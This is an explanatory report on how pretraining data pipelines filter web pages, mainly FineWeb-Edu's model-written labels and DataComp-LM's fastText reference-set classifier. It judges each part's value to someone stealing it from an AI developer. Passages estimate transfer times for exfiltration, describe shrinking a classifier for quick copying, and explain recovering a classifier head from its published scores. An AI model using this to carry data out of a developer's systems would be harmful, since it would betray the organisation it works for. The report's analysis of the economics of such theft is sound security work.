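# Quality classifiers and model-written labels as theft targets in AI training-data pipelines

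## How web pages become training data and what a thief could take

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Most of that text comes from the public web. Raw web pages are full of menus, advertisements, spam and copies of other pages, so developers use a sequence of programs, called a data pipeline, to sort the pages and discard most of them. In recent pipelines, a quality classifier does much of the sorting. This is a small model that scores each page, and the developer keeps or discards the page based on its score.

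AI developers often treat their curation strategies as "closely guarded trade secrets", according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data Meta and Mistral never released. The paper's team, at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, published a 15-trillion-token dataset called FineWeb and the code used to build it. Much of what outsiders know about pipelines comes from a few open projects like this.

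### The path of one page

The *FineWeb Datasheet* reproduces a sample record from FineWeb, a 69-token recipe for a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2007, fetched the page on 15 October 2021. It releases a new crawl every month or two. The April 2024 crawl held 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of HTML, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's companion report to the paper. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but that takes money and expertise, and many developers start from Common Crawl instead.

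Next, a program extracts the text by stripping the HTML and tries to keep the recipe while dropping the navigation bar. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version of each crawl, but Hugging Face found that this version kept too much menu text. For one 2019 crawl, it was about 25% larger than the text from an open-source extractor, and a model trained on it did worse. The next step is a language check, which FineWeb's pipeline does with fastText, a fast, simple text classifier based on words and short word sequences. It gave the recipe a score of 0.949 for English, well above the 0.65 that FineWeb requires.

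Removing duplicates is harder because copies are rarely exact. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which splits a page into overlapping runs of five words and uses 112 hash functions to turn each run into 112 numbers. The page's fingerprint consists of the smallest number from each function, divided into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of this for pages with similarity *s* is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7, 77% at 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85.

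The pipeline then applies hand-written rules. FineWeb discards a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Such rules can discard useful pages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, a dataset from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, found that a common rule on the share of alphabetic characters removed pages of mathematical formulas. The standard rule set would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion pages. After they dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted mathematics, science and code pages from all the rules, 34.2 billion remained.

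The recipe passed all of these stages, but it would probably fail the last one, the quality classifier, in FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face selected this stricter subset of FineWeb for educational value with the help of 460,000 model-written scores. The share of food and recipe pages is 2.1 percentage points lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb. Whether a page passes the classifier depends on a threshold, which can be a fixed score, such as 3 out of 5, or a percentage, such as the top 10% of pages.

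Developers still have to mix the pages above the threshold with each other and with other material. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, sorted its web pages into 480 buckets, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. It trained many tiny models on different topic proportions to choose the best blend, and repeated pages from the better tiers. Web pages made up 76% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, and academic PDFs, code and mathematics made up nearly all the rest. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberately keeping some middling and lower-quality pages to cover rare subjects and to help performance in very long training runs.

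Developers run the stages in different orders, but they always discard most of the documents. The Allen Institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Rules and the language check cut these to 38.8 billion, duplicate removal cut them to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion distinct web documents reached the final mix. Li, Zhou and colleagues cut 184.9 billion documents to 6.4 billion before their final sampling. The pages a developer selects from are called the candidate pool. The largest public pool, from the research project DataComp-LM, holds 200 billion documents and takes up 370 terabytes compressed.

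### Two ways to train a quality classifier

A classifier has to learn from examples, and developers obtain the examples in two ways.

One way to build a quality classifier is to train it on scores from a large language model. The developer draws a sample of pages, writes a scoring prompt (the instructions and criteria) and has an annotator model read and score each page. The scores, stored with the pages, are the annotation labels. A much smaller model then learns to predict them, because running a large model over billions of pages is expensive and a small one can imitate its scores for much less. Li, Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a 300-million-parameter model on the labels. It rates each page on nine qualities, including coherence, knowledge and reasoning, and assigns a topic in the same pass. Hugging Face built its classifier on an existing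 embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, so only a small final layer had to learn the scores. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses larger scorers, fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen models.

The other way, which needs no scores, is to pick a reference set, a small collection of texts that stand for good data, and train a classifier to tell them apart from random web pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did this in *DataComp-LM* with about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. The good examples were instruction-and-answer texts and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The classifier, fastText, looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words. It in effect estimates how much a page resembles the reference set, and the team kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. For Olmo 3,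 the Allen Institute followed the same recipe but added two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples.

With an annotator model, the developer's judgement lies in the scoring prompt and the model that applies it. With a reference set, it lies in the choice of texts, since the other half of the training examples is a random sample that anyone could draw. The two methods' thresholds also differ. A fixed score can be used on any collection of pages, but "the top 10%" gives a different cut-off score in each candidate pool, so a thief who knew the percentage would have to recompute the cut-off on their own pages.

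### Ablation runs

Developers use ablation runs to find out whether a rule or classifier improves the eventual model, because they can't tell by reading the pages. They train small models that differ only in one choice about the data, then compare their test scores. Penedo and colleagues used models of 1.71 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 28 billion tokens. For each version of the data they trained two models, on different random samples, to reduce the effect of luck. In total they trained over 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

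Removing duplicates across all 96 crawls at once left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models, though the team had expected it to help. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better. In one crawl from 2013, the tenth of the data that the global procedure kept was worse than the nine tenths it removed. A competitor who already knew that removing duplicates within each crawl works better could skip the experiment.

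Small training runs are useful because their results mostly predict those of large runs. Li, Fang and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes. The correlation with results at 7 billion parameters was 0.84 for models with 400 million parameters and 0.98 for models with 3 billion. One run at the smallest size takes 26 GPU hours, compared with 3,700 for training a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens.

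Two test scores, MMLU and CORE, recur in this literature. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing yields 25%. Small models often score close to that. Six of the 7-billion-parameter models that Li, Fang and colleagues trained while testing reference sets and thresholds scored between 24% and 29%, and differences within that range mean little. They therefore also report CORE, an average over 22 tasks that give more stable results for small models. They rescale each task's accuracy by (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate), so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%. On a four-option task, 70% accuracy becomes 60%.

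### What there is to take

A thief inside a developer's systems could copy the pipeline code, the classifier weights, the annotation labels, the scoring prompt, the reference set, the thresholds, the records of ablation runs or the finished dataset. Open projects publish these parts separately, so most of their sizes are easy to find. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu* collection lists the dataset, the classifier, an ablation model and 467,000 rows of labels as separate downloads. Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu-classifier* contains the weights and a text file of the scoring prompt. DataComp-LM's classifier is in mlfoundations' *fasttext-oh-eli5*. *FineWeb-HQ-Classifiers*, from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, contains only the thin final layers that run on top of an embedding model. Hyak's *fineweb edu*, a page of instructions for the University of Washington's computing cluster,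 gives a size for the finished dataset.

| Part | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | under 1 KB | a handful of numbers |
| Scoring prompt | 2 KB | full text in the *FineWeb Datasheet* |
| Records of ablation runs | kilobytes to megabytes; about 240 GB with the trained models | estimate from the 70 models of Penedo and colleagues |
| Pipeline code | a few MB | estimate for tens of thousands of lines |
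| Reference set | under 1 GB | estimate for the 200,000 texts of Li, Fang and colleagues |
| Annotation labels, with pages | 1 to 2 GB | estimate for 460,000 pages |
| Classifier weights | 16.6 MB, 438 MB or 2.39 GB | files from EPFL, Hugging Face and mlfoundations |
| Finished dataset | 8 TB (FineWeb-Edu) or 44 TB (FineWeb) | Hyak and Hugging Face |

The size estimates for labels and reference texts use an average of about 3,800 bytes per document, based on the Olmo 3 pool, where 9.7 billion documents take up 36.5 terabytes. The label file could be far smaller, about 25 megabytes, if a thief copied only the page identifiers and scores and then downloaded the text from Common Crawl, the public source of the pages.

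Large files are harder to steal because transferring them takes time and attracts notice. Over a one-gigabit connection, transferring the FineWeb-Edu classifier would take about four seconds, while all of FineWeb would take about four days. An employee could remember a threshold or the gist of a prompt without transferring any files.

### Measuring the thief's gain

How much depends on a part is a poor guide to what stealing it is worth. A stolen part is worth what it lets the thief do, less what the thief could have done anyway by rebuilding it from public sources and paying for the work. Written out:

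gain = value of the stolen part − (value of the rebuilt part − cost of rebuilding)

If a rebuilt part would work just as well as the stolen one, the thief gains only the cost of rebuilding. A classifier that shaped a billion-dollar model is then worth only a few thousand dollars to steal, if an equally good one would cost that much. If no rebuilt version would come close, the thief gains nearly the stolen part's full value. If rebuilding would cost more than the result is worth, nobody would do it, and the thief gains the full value. Estimating the gain therefore requires knowing, for each part, how much a substitute would cost and how much worse it would perform.

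A stolen part's value also depends on what else the thief has. To use classifier weights, the thief needs a large pool of extracted, deduplicated pages and the computers to score them. Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours.

### Two expectations

There is a good case that the classifier and its labels are the most valuable parts of the pipeline to steal, because the rest varies little between developers. *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as "largely homogeneous". Advantages from the earlier stages can also fade. In the FLUX comparisons, a pipeline called Blu-WERP led DataComp-LM's after text extraction, but much of that lead was gone once both had applied their rules. By contrast, Li, Fang and colleagues concluded that filtering with a model is key to a good training set, and found that details of the filtering model moved MMLU from 35% to 44% for models of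 the same size and training length. On this view, the developer's knowledge of what makes a page worth reading is in the classifier, a file of a few hundred megabytes, rather than in the pipeline code.

One could also expect the opposite, because little goes into that file. A few hundred thousand labels suffice, any capable language model can write them, and the open projects have published the full method. The engineering looks harder. Hugging Face listed building a codebase that could handle the volume of data among its main challenges, the Allen Institute wrote a new tool to remove duplicates at the scale of trillions of tokens, and the Laguna developers built their own HTML parser. Early stages can matter as much as the classifier. In DataComp-LM's tests with models of 1.4 billion parameters, replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text with a better extraction raised CORE from 20.7 to 24.1,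 while adding the best classifier to a later version of the pipeline raised it from 27.5 to 30.2. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that their models scored about the same with the classifier filter as with rules alone, and worse without the step that removes pages with near-identical meaning. The classifier was still useful later in their pipeline, since results fell when they stopped using its scores and a diversity measure to decide which pages to sample more often.

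Much of the engineering is public too, which weakens the case for its value to a thief. Hugging Face, the DataComp-LM team and the Allen Institute all released their processing code, and the extractor behind the gain from 20.7 to 24.1 is free software. The value of the theft therefore depends on how much worse a rebuilt classifier is than the original, and on whether a company's private code does anything that the public code cannot.

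## FineWeb-Edu and its 460,000 model-written scores

Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu in June 2024, along with the tools it used to make the dataset. One team built both the pipeline code and the classifier and tested both with the same kind of small model, so the two can be compared. The team first wrote the code that turned 96 crawls into FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, then trained a classifier that cut these to 1.3 trillion.

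### Extracting the text

The extractor that beat Common Crawl's ready-made text is a free program called trafilatura. Hugging Face chose it over other free extractors by looking at samples of their output. It didn't train models to compare them, so another extractor might have done better. Extraction is one of the most expensive steps in the pipeline, and Hugging Face considers the ready-made text a reasonable choice for teams with less money.

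Next, the code checked the language, removed adult sites using a public blocklist, and applied rules from MassiveText, the web dataset used to train DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher. The team did not change the rules' thresholds. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

### Removing duplicates

When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all the crawls at once, they worked from the newest crawl to the oldest, deleting every page that matched one in a newer crawl. The program compared older crawls with more of the others, and the oldest lost as much as 90% of their text. A model trained on the remaining text scored far below one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier open dataset.

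In the 2013 crawl where the discarded text proved better than the text that was kept, the procedure had kept 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, before training a model on it. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

Hugging Face suspects that pages with no match in any other crawl tend to be worse. This would make sense, since good pages often stay online for years and other sites copy them. Deduplication then removes the old crawl's copy because a newer crawl contains a match. Spam that went offline soon after the old crawl has no match, so it stays in the dataset.

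Removing duplicates within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens, which matched RefinedWeb in quality. The team then tried four milder ways of removing the duplicates that remained across crawls, but all four made the models worse. Keeping one page per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens, and three methods of deleting repeated lines removed 77.8% to 85%.

These experiments needed long training runs, because duplicates hardly show up in a small sample. Suppose the 20 trillion tokens were 100 copies of the same 200 billion. A random sample of 1 billion tokens would contain almost no page twice, but most pages would appear several times in a sample of 1 trillion. The team therefore trained on 350 billion tokens for these tests instead of the usual 28 billion.

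The compute needed for such a run can be estimated from another experiment, in which Hugging Face trained 192 models of about the same size on 27 billion tokens each. That took over 60,000 H100 hours, or about 310 per model. At this rate, a run on 350 billion tokens takes about 4,000 hours. Comparing seven versions of the data (all duplicates left in, global removal, removal per crawl and the four milder methods) would take about 28,000 hours even with only one model for each, and a competitor who already knew which version worked best would save roughly that much.

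### From 50 statistics to three rules

At this point FineWeb still trailed C4, a much smaller dataset that Google released in 2019, on HellaSwag. In this test, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short everyday scene. Penedo and colleagues therefore tried C4's filtering rules. The most effective single rule deletes lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The other rules target things like curly brackets, cookie notices and "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. Together they removed only about 7% and helped more than the punctuation rule alone. The team adopted them without the punctuation rule.

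The team then looked for rules of its own, using the good and bad versions of the same 2013 crawl that it had after the failed duplicate removal. It computed more than 50 statistics for both, such as the average line length and the share of repeated lines, and picked those that differed most between the two versions. For each of these, it looked for a cutoff to identify the bad pages. It chose the 12% minimum for lines ending in punctuation because pages below it were much more common in the bad version.

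This produced 16 candidate rules. The team trained models on the data left after applying each rule and kept three, which discard pages with too few lines ending in punctuation, too many short lines or too much repeated text. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

The differences behind this choice were small enough that some of the ranking is probably luck. The average scores for all 16 candidates ranged from 42.03% to 42.93%, and the highest belonged to a rule on line length that the team didn't keep.

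The paper also gives two different thresholds for repeated text, 0.1 in the description of the rule and 0.01 in the list of all candidates. Someone rebuilding the pipeline from the paper would have to try both or look up the value in the released code. A thief who copied the code for a company's private pipeline would have the exact settings, unlike someone who had only heard an employee describe it.

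FineWeb, the result of all these steps, produced better models than the other open web datasets of the time. Hugging Face had trained the 192 models, two per crawl, to compare the crawls, and some crawls gave far worse results than others. The team checked for changes in the most common web addresses and for leaked test questions but found no conclusive cause. The ranking of the crawls takes up a few kilobytes, but producing it took over 60,000 GPU hours.

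### The scoring prompt

For the classifier, Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 random pages from the part of FineWeb that came from an early 2024 crawl. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with public weights from Meta, score each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. The scoring prompt contains five criteria, and a page earns a point for each one it meets:

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also has advertisements.
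2. It touches on matters relevant to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way.
3. It introduces key concepts from school curricula and is coherent, though it may be incomplete or partly too hard for schoolchildren.
4. It is highly useful for teaching "for a level not higher than grade school", like a textbook chapter with exercises.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at that level, thorough and easy to follow, with no complex content.

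The model then justifies the total in up to 100 words and gives the score in a fixed, machine-readable format. The team borrowed the point-adding method from earlier research on models that judge their own answers. When the team compared several prompt formats, this method worked better than asking for a single overall rating, apparently because the model assesses each criterion in turn.

The criteria focus on school-level material to keep Llama from favouring very technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. An excellent page on an advanced subject can therefore miss the fourth and fifth points. The third criterion allows material that is too hard for schoolchildren, so a threshold of 3 keeps some advanced pages, while a threshold of 4 would exclude most of them.

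Hugging Face also tried two Mistral models as annotators. Mixtral-8x22B gave scores similar to Llama's, while the smaller Mixtral-8x7B gave higher scores and did not fully keep to the scale. Averaging all three models' scores produced higher scores, and a classifier trained on the averages selected worse data than one trained on Llama's scores alone. The team thinks the averages let in more low-quality pages.

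### Training the classifier

The embedding model inside the classifier is snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which the data company Snowflake had published for use in search. This model turns a page into 768 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₇₆₈. A regression head, which is a final layer that outputs a single number, multiplies each of them by a weight and adds a constant:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*x*₇₆₈ + *b*

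Penedo and colleagues froze the embedding model, so training did not change how it represents a page. They held back 50,000 of the labeled pages and trained the head on the other 410,000, going through them 20 times. Of the versions saved during training, they chose the one whose scores agreed best with Llama's on the held-back pages.

The code rounds each score to a whole number, so a threshold of 3 admits everything from about 2.5 upwards. The lowest score in the preview on Hugging Face's dataset page is 2.52. A conference abstract on gamma-ray bursts scored 2.77 there, a page about an ancient Chinese calendar that supposedly predicts a baby's sex scored 3.13, and a museum's introduction to Mexican American history scored 4.06. None of the five criteria in the prompt concerns whether a page is true, and the calendar page does resemble teaching material.

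### How closely the classifier copies Llama

Hugging Face reports that the classifier has an F1 score of 82% at a threshold of 3, but an accuracy of only 71% over all six scores. Its detailed results for 46,867 pages the classifier had not trained on help explain the gap. The table shows how many of these pages the classifier would keep at each score given by Llama.

| Llama's score | Pages | Pages the classifier keeps | Share kept |
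|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 70 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 764 | 7% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 1,867 | 55% |
| 4 | 807 | 705 | 87% |
| 5 | 125 | 107 | 86% |

The 71% includes only predictions that match Llama's score exactly. Many of the errors don't change which pages are kept. Of the 125 pages that Llama scored 5, the classifier gave a 5 to only one, but it gave 106 of the others a 3 or a 4, which is enough to keep them. It was within one point of Llama's score on 99% of all pages.

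F1 at the threshold measures only whether the classifier and Llama agree on keeping a page. It combines precision, the share of the pages kept by the classifier that Llama would also keep, with recall, the share of Llama's choices that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In these results, precision is 76% and recall is 62%, which gives an F1 of 68% for the pages to keep. The F1 for the pages to discard is 97%, because most pages are obviously poor. The average of the two is 83%, so the 82% that Hugging Face reports is probably also an average. That average overstates how well the classifier finds good pages. The classifier misses 38% of the pages that Llama would keep, and Llama would discard about a quarter of the pages that the classifier keeps.

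Most of these mistakes involve pages that Llama scored 2 or 3. Hugging Face attributes them mainly to noise in Llama's labels, and a page near the border might well get a different score if Llama rated it again.

The weights are therefore an imperfect copy of the labels. With the labels, a thief could train a new classifier on a better embedding model and perhaps recover some of the missed pages. The weights alone would reproduce the same mistakes. But FineWeb-Edu worked well despite these mistakes, so a substitute classifier may not need to match the original on every page.

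### What the filter improved

Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and from FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin over guessing grew by half, from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best open dataset on this test, needed 300 billion.

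ARC tests grade-school science, which is close to the kind of text that scores highly under the prompt, so a large gain there is not surprising. The average improvement across all the project's tests was only about 2%, still more than the roughly 1% from the three rules, though the team measured the rules in shorter runs. To get its gain, the classifier removed 92% of the tokens, compared with 22% for the rules.

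The threshold of 3 was a compromise. According to Hugging Face, higher thresholds further improved scores on knowledge and reasoning but clearly lowered them on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. Even at 3, the HellaSwag score fell slightly in the long run. A threshold of 2 kept 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, and produced models that were weaker but still better than those trained on unfiltered FineWeb. Hugging Face also released this larger version, which developers may prefer if they plan to train on many trillions of tokens, because with the smaller one they would have to repeat each page several times.

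Hugging Face also tested whether FineWeb-Edu needed further deduplication. Removing the remaining duplicates made no difference to models in training runs on 350 billion tokens. The kind of deduplication that had harmed the unfiltered crawls may do less damage once a classifier has removed the spam.

### What the filter made worse

Penedo and colleagues also measured how well the two sets of models predict different kinds of text. They used perplexity, which they calculated from the probability *p* that a model gives to each token that actually comes next:

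perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A perplexity of 100 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Kind of text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Program code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| General web pages (C4) | 12.7 | 15.6 |
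| Wikipedia on culture and the arts | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets associated with white speakers | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets associated with African American speakers | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu models are better at science, mathematics and code and worse at nearly all informal text. They improved on scientific papers even though the team had written the prompt to avoid favouring such papers. The mix of topics changed in a similar way, with FineWeb-Edu having a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

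Performance fell most on tweets, particularly those associated with African American speakers, where perplexity more than doubled. Hugging Face had built FineWeb without classifiers that compare pages with a reference text such as Wikipedia, because these remove a disproportionate amount of text in some dialects. The FineWeb-Edu classifier doesn't use a reference text, but a prompt that rewards textbook-like writing seems to have had much the same effect.

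A model trained only on FineWeb-Edu would be weak at casual language. The classifier is therefore most useful to someone who also knows what other data to mix with its output, and that information is not in the weights or the labels.

### Where the computing time went

Most of the computing went into experiments. The label estimate is a rough calculation, and the other figures come from Hugging Face and Penedo et al.

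| Work | H100 hours |
|---|---|
| Ablation runs, over 70 models | about 80,000 |
| Comparison of crawls, 192 models | over 60,000 |
| Scoring all of FineWeb with the classifier | 6,000 |
| Writing the labels with Llama | probably a few hundred at most |

A page and the prompt together come to about 1,400 tokens, so labeling 460,000 pages means processing about 640 million tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token, or 9 × 10¹⁹ in total. This would take an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed about 60 hours. Writing the justifications is slower than reading the pages, so the actual time could be several times higher.

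Producing the labels thus took well under 1% of the computing time, and so did training the head. Even scoring the whole dataset took less than a tenth of the time used by the ablation runs. Those 80,000 hours covered the entire project, including tests of extraction, duplicate removal, rules and educational thresholds, so they can't all be attributed to developing the code. But many of them were used to choose settings that now take up a few lines of it.

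### How many numbers the team trained

Nearly all of the classifier's 438 MB is Snowflake's embedding model, which anyone can download. PromptLayer's catalogue entry for the model, *snowflake-arctic-embed-m*, lists 109 million parameters and an output of 768 numbers. At four bytes each, those parameters take up 436 MB, the size of the file Snowflake distributes.

The regression head has 768 weights and one constant, which together take up 3,076 bytes. But the file from Hugging Face is about 2 MB larger than Snowflake's. The difference is probably a pooling layer, which many models of this type have between the embedding and the head. It would have 768 × 768 weights and 768 constants, or 590,592 numbers, and take up 2.36 MB.

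Snowflake tells users to load a larger model in the same family without a pooling layer, which also suggests that the published models don't include a trained one. If so, the software would have created one with random values when Hugging Face added its head. The team froze only the embedding and encoder layers, so training would have adjusted the pooling layer along with the head.

| Part | Numbers | Size |
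|---|---|---|
| Regression head | 769 | 3,076 bytes |
| Pooling layer, if present | 590,592 | 2.36 MB |
| Both together | 591,361 | 2.37 MB |
| Snowflake's embedding model | 109 million | 436 MB |

On this count, the team trained about 0.5% of the numbers in the file. A thief stealing a private classifier built the same way could skip the public 436 MB and copy only the rest. The thief would have to copy the pooling layer even if it had kept its random starting values, because Snowflake's file does not contain them.

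Some classifiers are published without their embedding model, which confirms how small the trained part can be. EPFL trained heads that reduce 768 numbers to 256 and then to a single score. If the last step is a plain linear layer, each head has 197,121 parameters and takes up 0.79 MB. Heads for 21 languages would then total 16.6 MB, which matches the size of the published collection.

An outsider can also recover a head this simple from the data it has scored. FineWeb-Edu lists the classifier's score next to each page, and anyone can compute the page's embedding with Snowflake's model. If the head is purely linear, each page gives one equation with 769 unknowns. The published scores are rounded, but a few thousand pages should be enough to work out the weights fairly closely. With a pooling layer, the relation is more complicated, so an outsider would need many more pages and would have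 to train a copy instead of solving equations. In either case, someone who steals a dataset with its scores attached can recover much of the classifier.

### What the public release shows

A thief gains nothing by stealing FineWeb-Edu, because all of it is public. The data licence requires only attribution, and the classifier has a permissive software licence. The value of a stolen classifier for educational English pages, or of stolen code that processes Common Crawl, can be judged by comparing it with this free alternative.

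The classifier's training script is only 3.98 kB and the script that scores pages is 2.25 kB, according to Hugging Face's file list. Both rely on general-purpose software libraries, so the classifier's own code contains little worth stealing. The code for the earlier steps is much larger and had to run on thousands of processor cores at once. Hugging Face published it as datatrove, a text-processing library, along with the exact scripts for FineWeb.

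The labels have proved useful beyond the classifier they were made for. On the dataset's discussion page, in *Do you have samples with scores in 0-1.5 range?*, a user named RASMUS asked for low-scoring pages to translate for a Finnish classifier. The filter had removed such pages from the finished dataset, so Hugging Face pointed to the labelled pages, about 70% of which score below 2. A thief who took only a company's finished dataset would likewise have no examples of what the company rejects. NVIDIA also used the same sample of pages, but had Mixtral 8x22B score them again, according to its *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier*.

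The weights of the Hugging Face classifier are convenient for anyone who wants exactly this filter, and NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data includes the classifier as a ready-made step. But Hugging Face warns that it may do worse on other datasets, on university-level content and on specialised subjects. To select program code, the company reused the training software but collected new labels. Its *stack edu classifier cpp*, which rates C++ programs, learned from 500,000 files that Llama 3.1 had scored for their value in teaching programming.

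This suggests that the method is worth more than any one set of weights, at least to a developer who works with several kinds of data. The method is public, but a company's private prompt could still be valuable if it included a finding that took many experiments, such as the effect of aiming at school level, though anyone can start from Hugging Face's prompt.

### What came after FineWeb-Edu

Hugging Face kept adding new crawls to FineWeb-Edu until July 2025, when it added those from January to June of that year. In August 2026, the dataset's page showed 408,630 downloads for the previous month.

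After two versions of FineWeb, the Hugging Face team felt it had more or less exhausted the web pages in Common Crawl, so it turned to the PDF files in the same crawls. *FinePDFs* (2025) offers 3 trillion tokens from these files and again includes educational scores for the documents. Hugging Face's English classifier for PDFs has 0.4 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the one for FineWeb-Edu.

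Others have built new filters on the same pages, such as EPFL's FineWeb-HQ, which keeps the 10% of FineWeb that its small classifier heads score highest. By 2026, pipelines such as those behind *CuraWeb* and Olmo 3 used several scores per page or a range of quality tiers instead of a single cutoff score of 3. To match these newer pipelines, a thief would need the rules for combining and repeating pages as well as the classifier.

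## DataComp-LM and the choice of reference examples

DataComp-LM appeared in June 2024, the same month as FineWeb-Edu, as a contest in selecting training data. The organisers fix the model and the training code, and the entrants choose the data, whereas in most machine-learning contests the data is fixed and the entrants build models. If one entry clearly outscores another, the data is almost certainly the reason.

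### How the contest works

An entrant first picks one of five scales, each with its own model size and training length.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 |
| 1B-5x | 1.4 billion | 144 billion | 1,200 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 |

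The entrant then receives a random part of the candidate pool, with about 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on. The entrant can therefore discard 98% of the text without repeating any of the rest. One track allows only pages from the pool, and another lets entrants mix in outside sources. The training code sets everything else, and the organisers test each model on 53 tasks, including the 22 that make up CORE.

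Li, Fang and colleagues ran 416 experiments to set a baseline for entrants to beat. They first rebuilt the RefinedWeb pipeline, which extracts text, applies hand-written rules and removes duplicates but has no quality classifier. Then they tried adding different filters.

### Seven filters

The team compared seven filters at the 1B-1x scale.

| Filter added to the pipeline | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
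| Keep the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with near-identical meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on top of an embedding model | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether each page would be useful for training | 28.6 |
| Keep pages whose words a language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Keep pages where a language model is confident about its likeliest next words | 29.2 |
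| fastText with the best reference set | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did slightly worse than no filter. The simplest classifier, fastText, did best, and it also takes little compute to run. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small language models for devices such as phones, says fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU. Hugging Face's classifier needed 6,000 GPU hours for about as much text.

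The result doesn't show that reference sets beat model-written scores in general, because asking a language model one question about each page is a cruder method than Hugging Face's, which uses five criteria and trains a classifier on the scores. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer comparison, using models of 1 billion parameters. The results were effectively tied, with the DataComp-LM reference set averaging 51.37% over nine tests and a BERT classifier (an older type of language model) combined with scores from Llama averaging 51.28%.

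### Inside the classifier

Half of the classifier's roughly 400,000 training documents were random web pages from the rebuilt RefinedWeb. fastText stores a row of numbers, 100 by default, for every word in its training data and for pairs of adjacent words. To score a page, it averages the rows for the page's words and pairs, then compares the average with a row for each label, "high quality" and "Common Crawl".

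With only two labels, this calculation can be simplified. Multiplying a word's 100 numbers by the difference between the two label rows and adding up the products gives a single number *a* for that word, which never changes from page to page. For a page with *n* words and pairs, the score is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*))

An average of 0 gives the page a score of 50%, an average of 1 gives 73%, and an average of 2 gives 88%. The classifier is therefore equivalent to a long list of words and word pairs with a number for each. It can't detect whether an explanation is correct, and shuffling the explanation's sentences would barely change the score.

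The 2.39 GB file is much larger than it needs to be. With fastText's default settings, 2 million rows for word pairs take 800 MB, which leaves room for just under 4 million words. Replacing each row with the single number it contributes to the score would shrink the nearly 6 million rows to about 23 MB, plus the list of words, without changing any score. A thief could copy a private classifier of this type, shrunk this way, in under a second over a fast connection.

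### Changing only the reference set

The most important comparison for a thief is at the 7B-1x scale, where Li, Fang and colleagues changed only the reference set and kept the fastText settings, the random pages and the 10% threshold the same.

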